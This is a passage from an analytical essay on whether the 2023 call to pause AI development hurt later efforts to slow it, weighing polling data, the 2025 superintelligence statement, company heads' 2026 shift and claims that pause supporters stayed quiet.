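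The superintelligence statement is a fairer comparison, because the Future of Life Institute organised both it and the 2023 letter, and both called for a stop. The later statement set no time limit, so it called for much more, yet it gained over three times as many signatures. Its supporters were also unusually varied, from Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. However, anyone could sign either document, and famous names attracted publicity. No head of a leading AI company signed the 2025 statement. The response shows that the letter hadn't put off the public, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the letter had put off the people who could pause development.

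Opinion polls point the same way. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

The jump came in the year of the letter, but tens of millions of people also first tried ChatGPT that year, so the letter may not have caused it. Concern in the poll didn't fall back after the six months passed without a pause or a catastrophe. If the public had decided the letter was a false alarm, concern would probably have declined at least a little.

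People who worry about AI don't necessarily want to pause it, and poll answers about a pause depend heavily on the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities worded the question differently in a survey the same month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. In October 2025, a poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe. All three polls suggest considerable support, but because they asked different questions, we can't tell from them whether support rose or fell.

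Company heads may have supported the 2026 calls to slow down mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors, the two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind. Neither reason was related to the letter, so the growth in support doesn't show that earlier campaigns helped in the way Elmore would expect. But it does show that people can still change their minds after a failed call when the evidence changes.

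### Why do people avoid the word "pause"?

The staff statement refers to pacing and an "option to buy time", and Amodei insisted that pacing didn't mean halting. There are simpler explanations for this wording than that the 2023 letter had discredited the word "pause". Amodei thinks stopping AI development is undesirable, so he has no reason to call for a pause. The employees wanted signatures from people who disagreed about what to do next, and a vaguer word makes those easier to get. Companies also have to worry about antitrust law, and an agreement to pause sounds more like an agreement to restrict output than an agreement to be careful does.

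The idea was also unpopular among AI experts before the letter, so the letter can't have caused that earlier unpopularity. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast told Elmore that people interested in AI had long considered pausing "basically a non-option".

Supporters of a halt may have made the problem worse by keeping quiet. In 2023 Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accused many people in AI safety of privately wanting AI development to stop while publicly backing milder policies to protect their influence. They argue that this made those who openly asked for a halt look like a tiny minority. They add that Amodei had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that AI companies used this against people who openly supported a halt.

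Leahy and Gabe name few of the people they accuse and don't show how common the behaviour was. Some of those people may not have believed that development should stop. Others may have wanted a halt but thought a weaker policy had a better chance, which isn't dishonest as long as they admit it when asked. Still, if Leahy and Gabe are even partly right, some of the reluctance to say "pause" comes from supporters who are each waiting for others to say it first. That is also an assurance game, but it is much easier to solve than a pause because people only have to say what they think.
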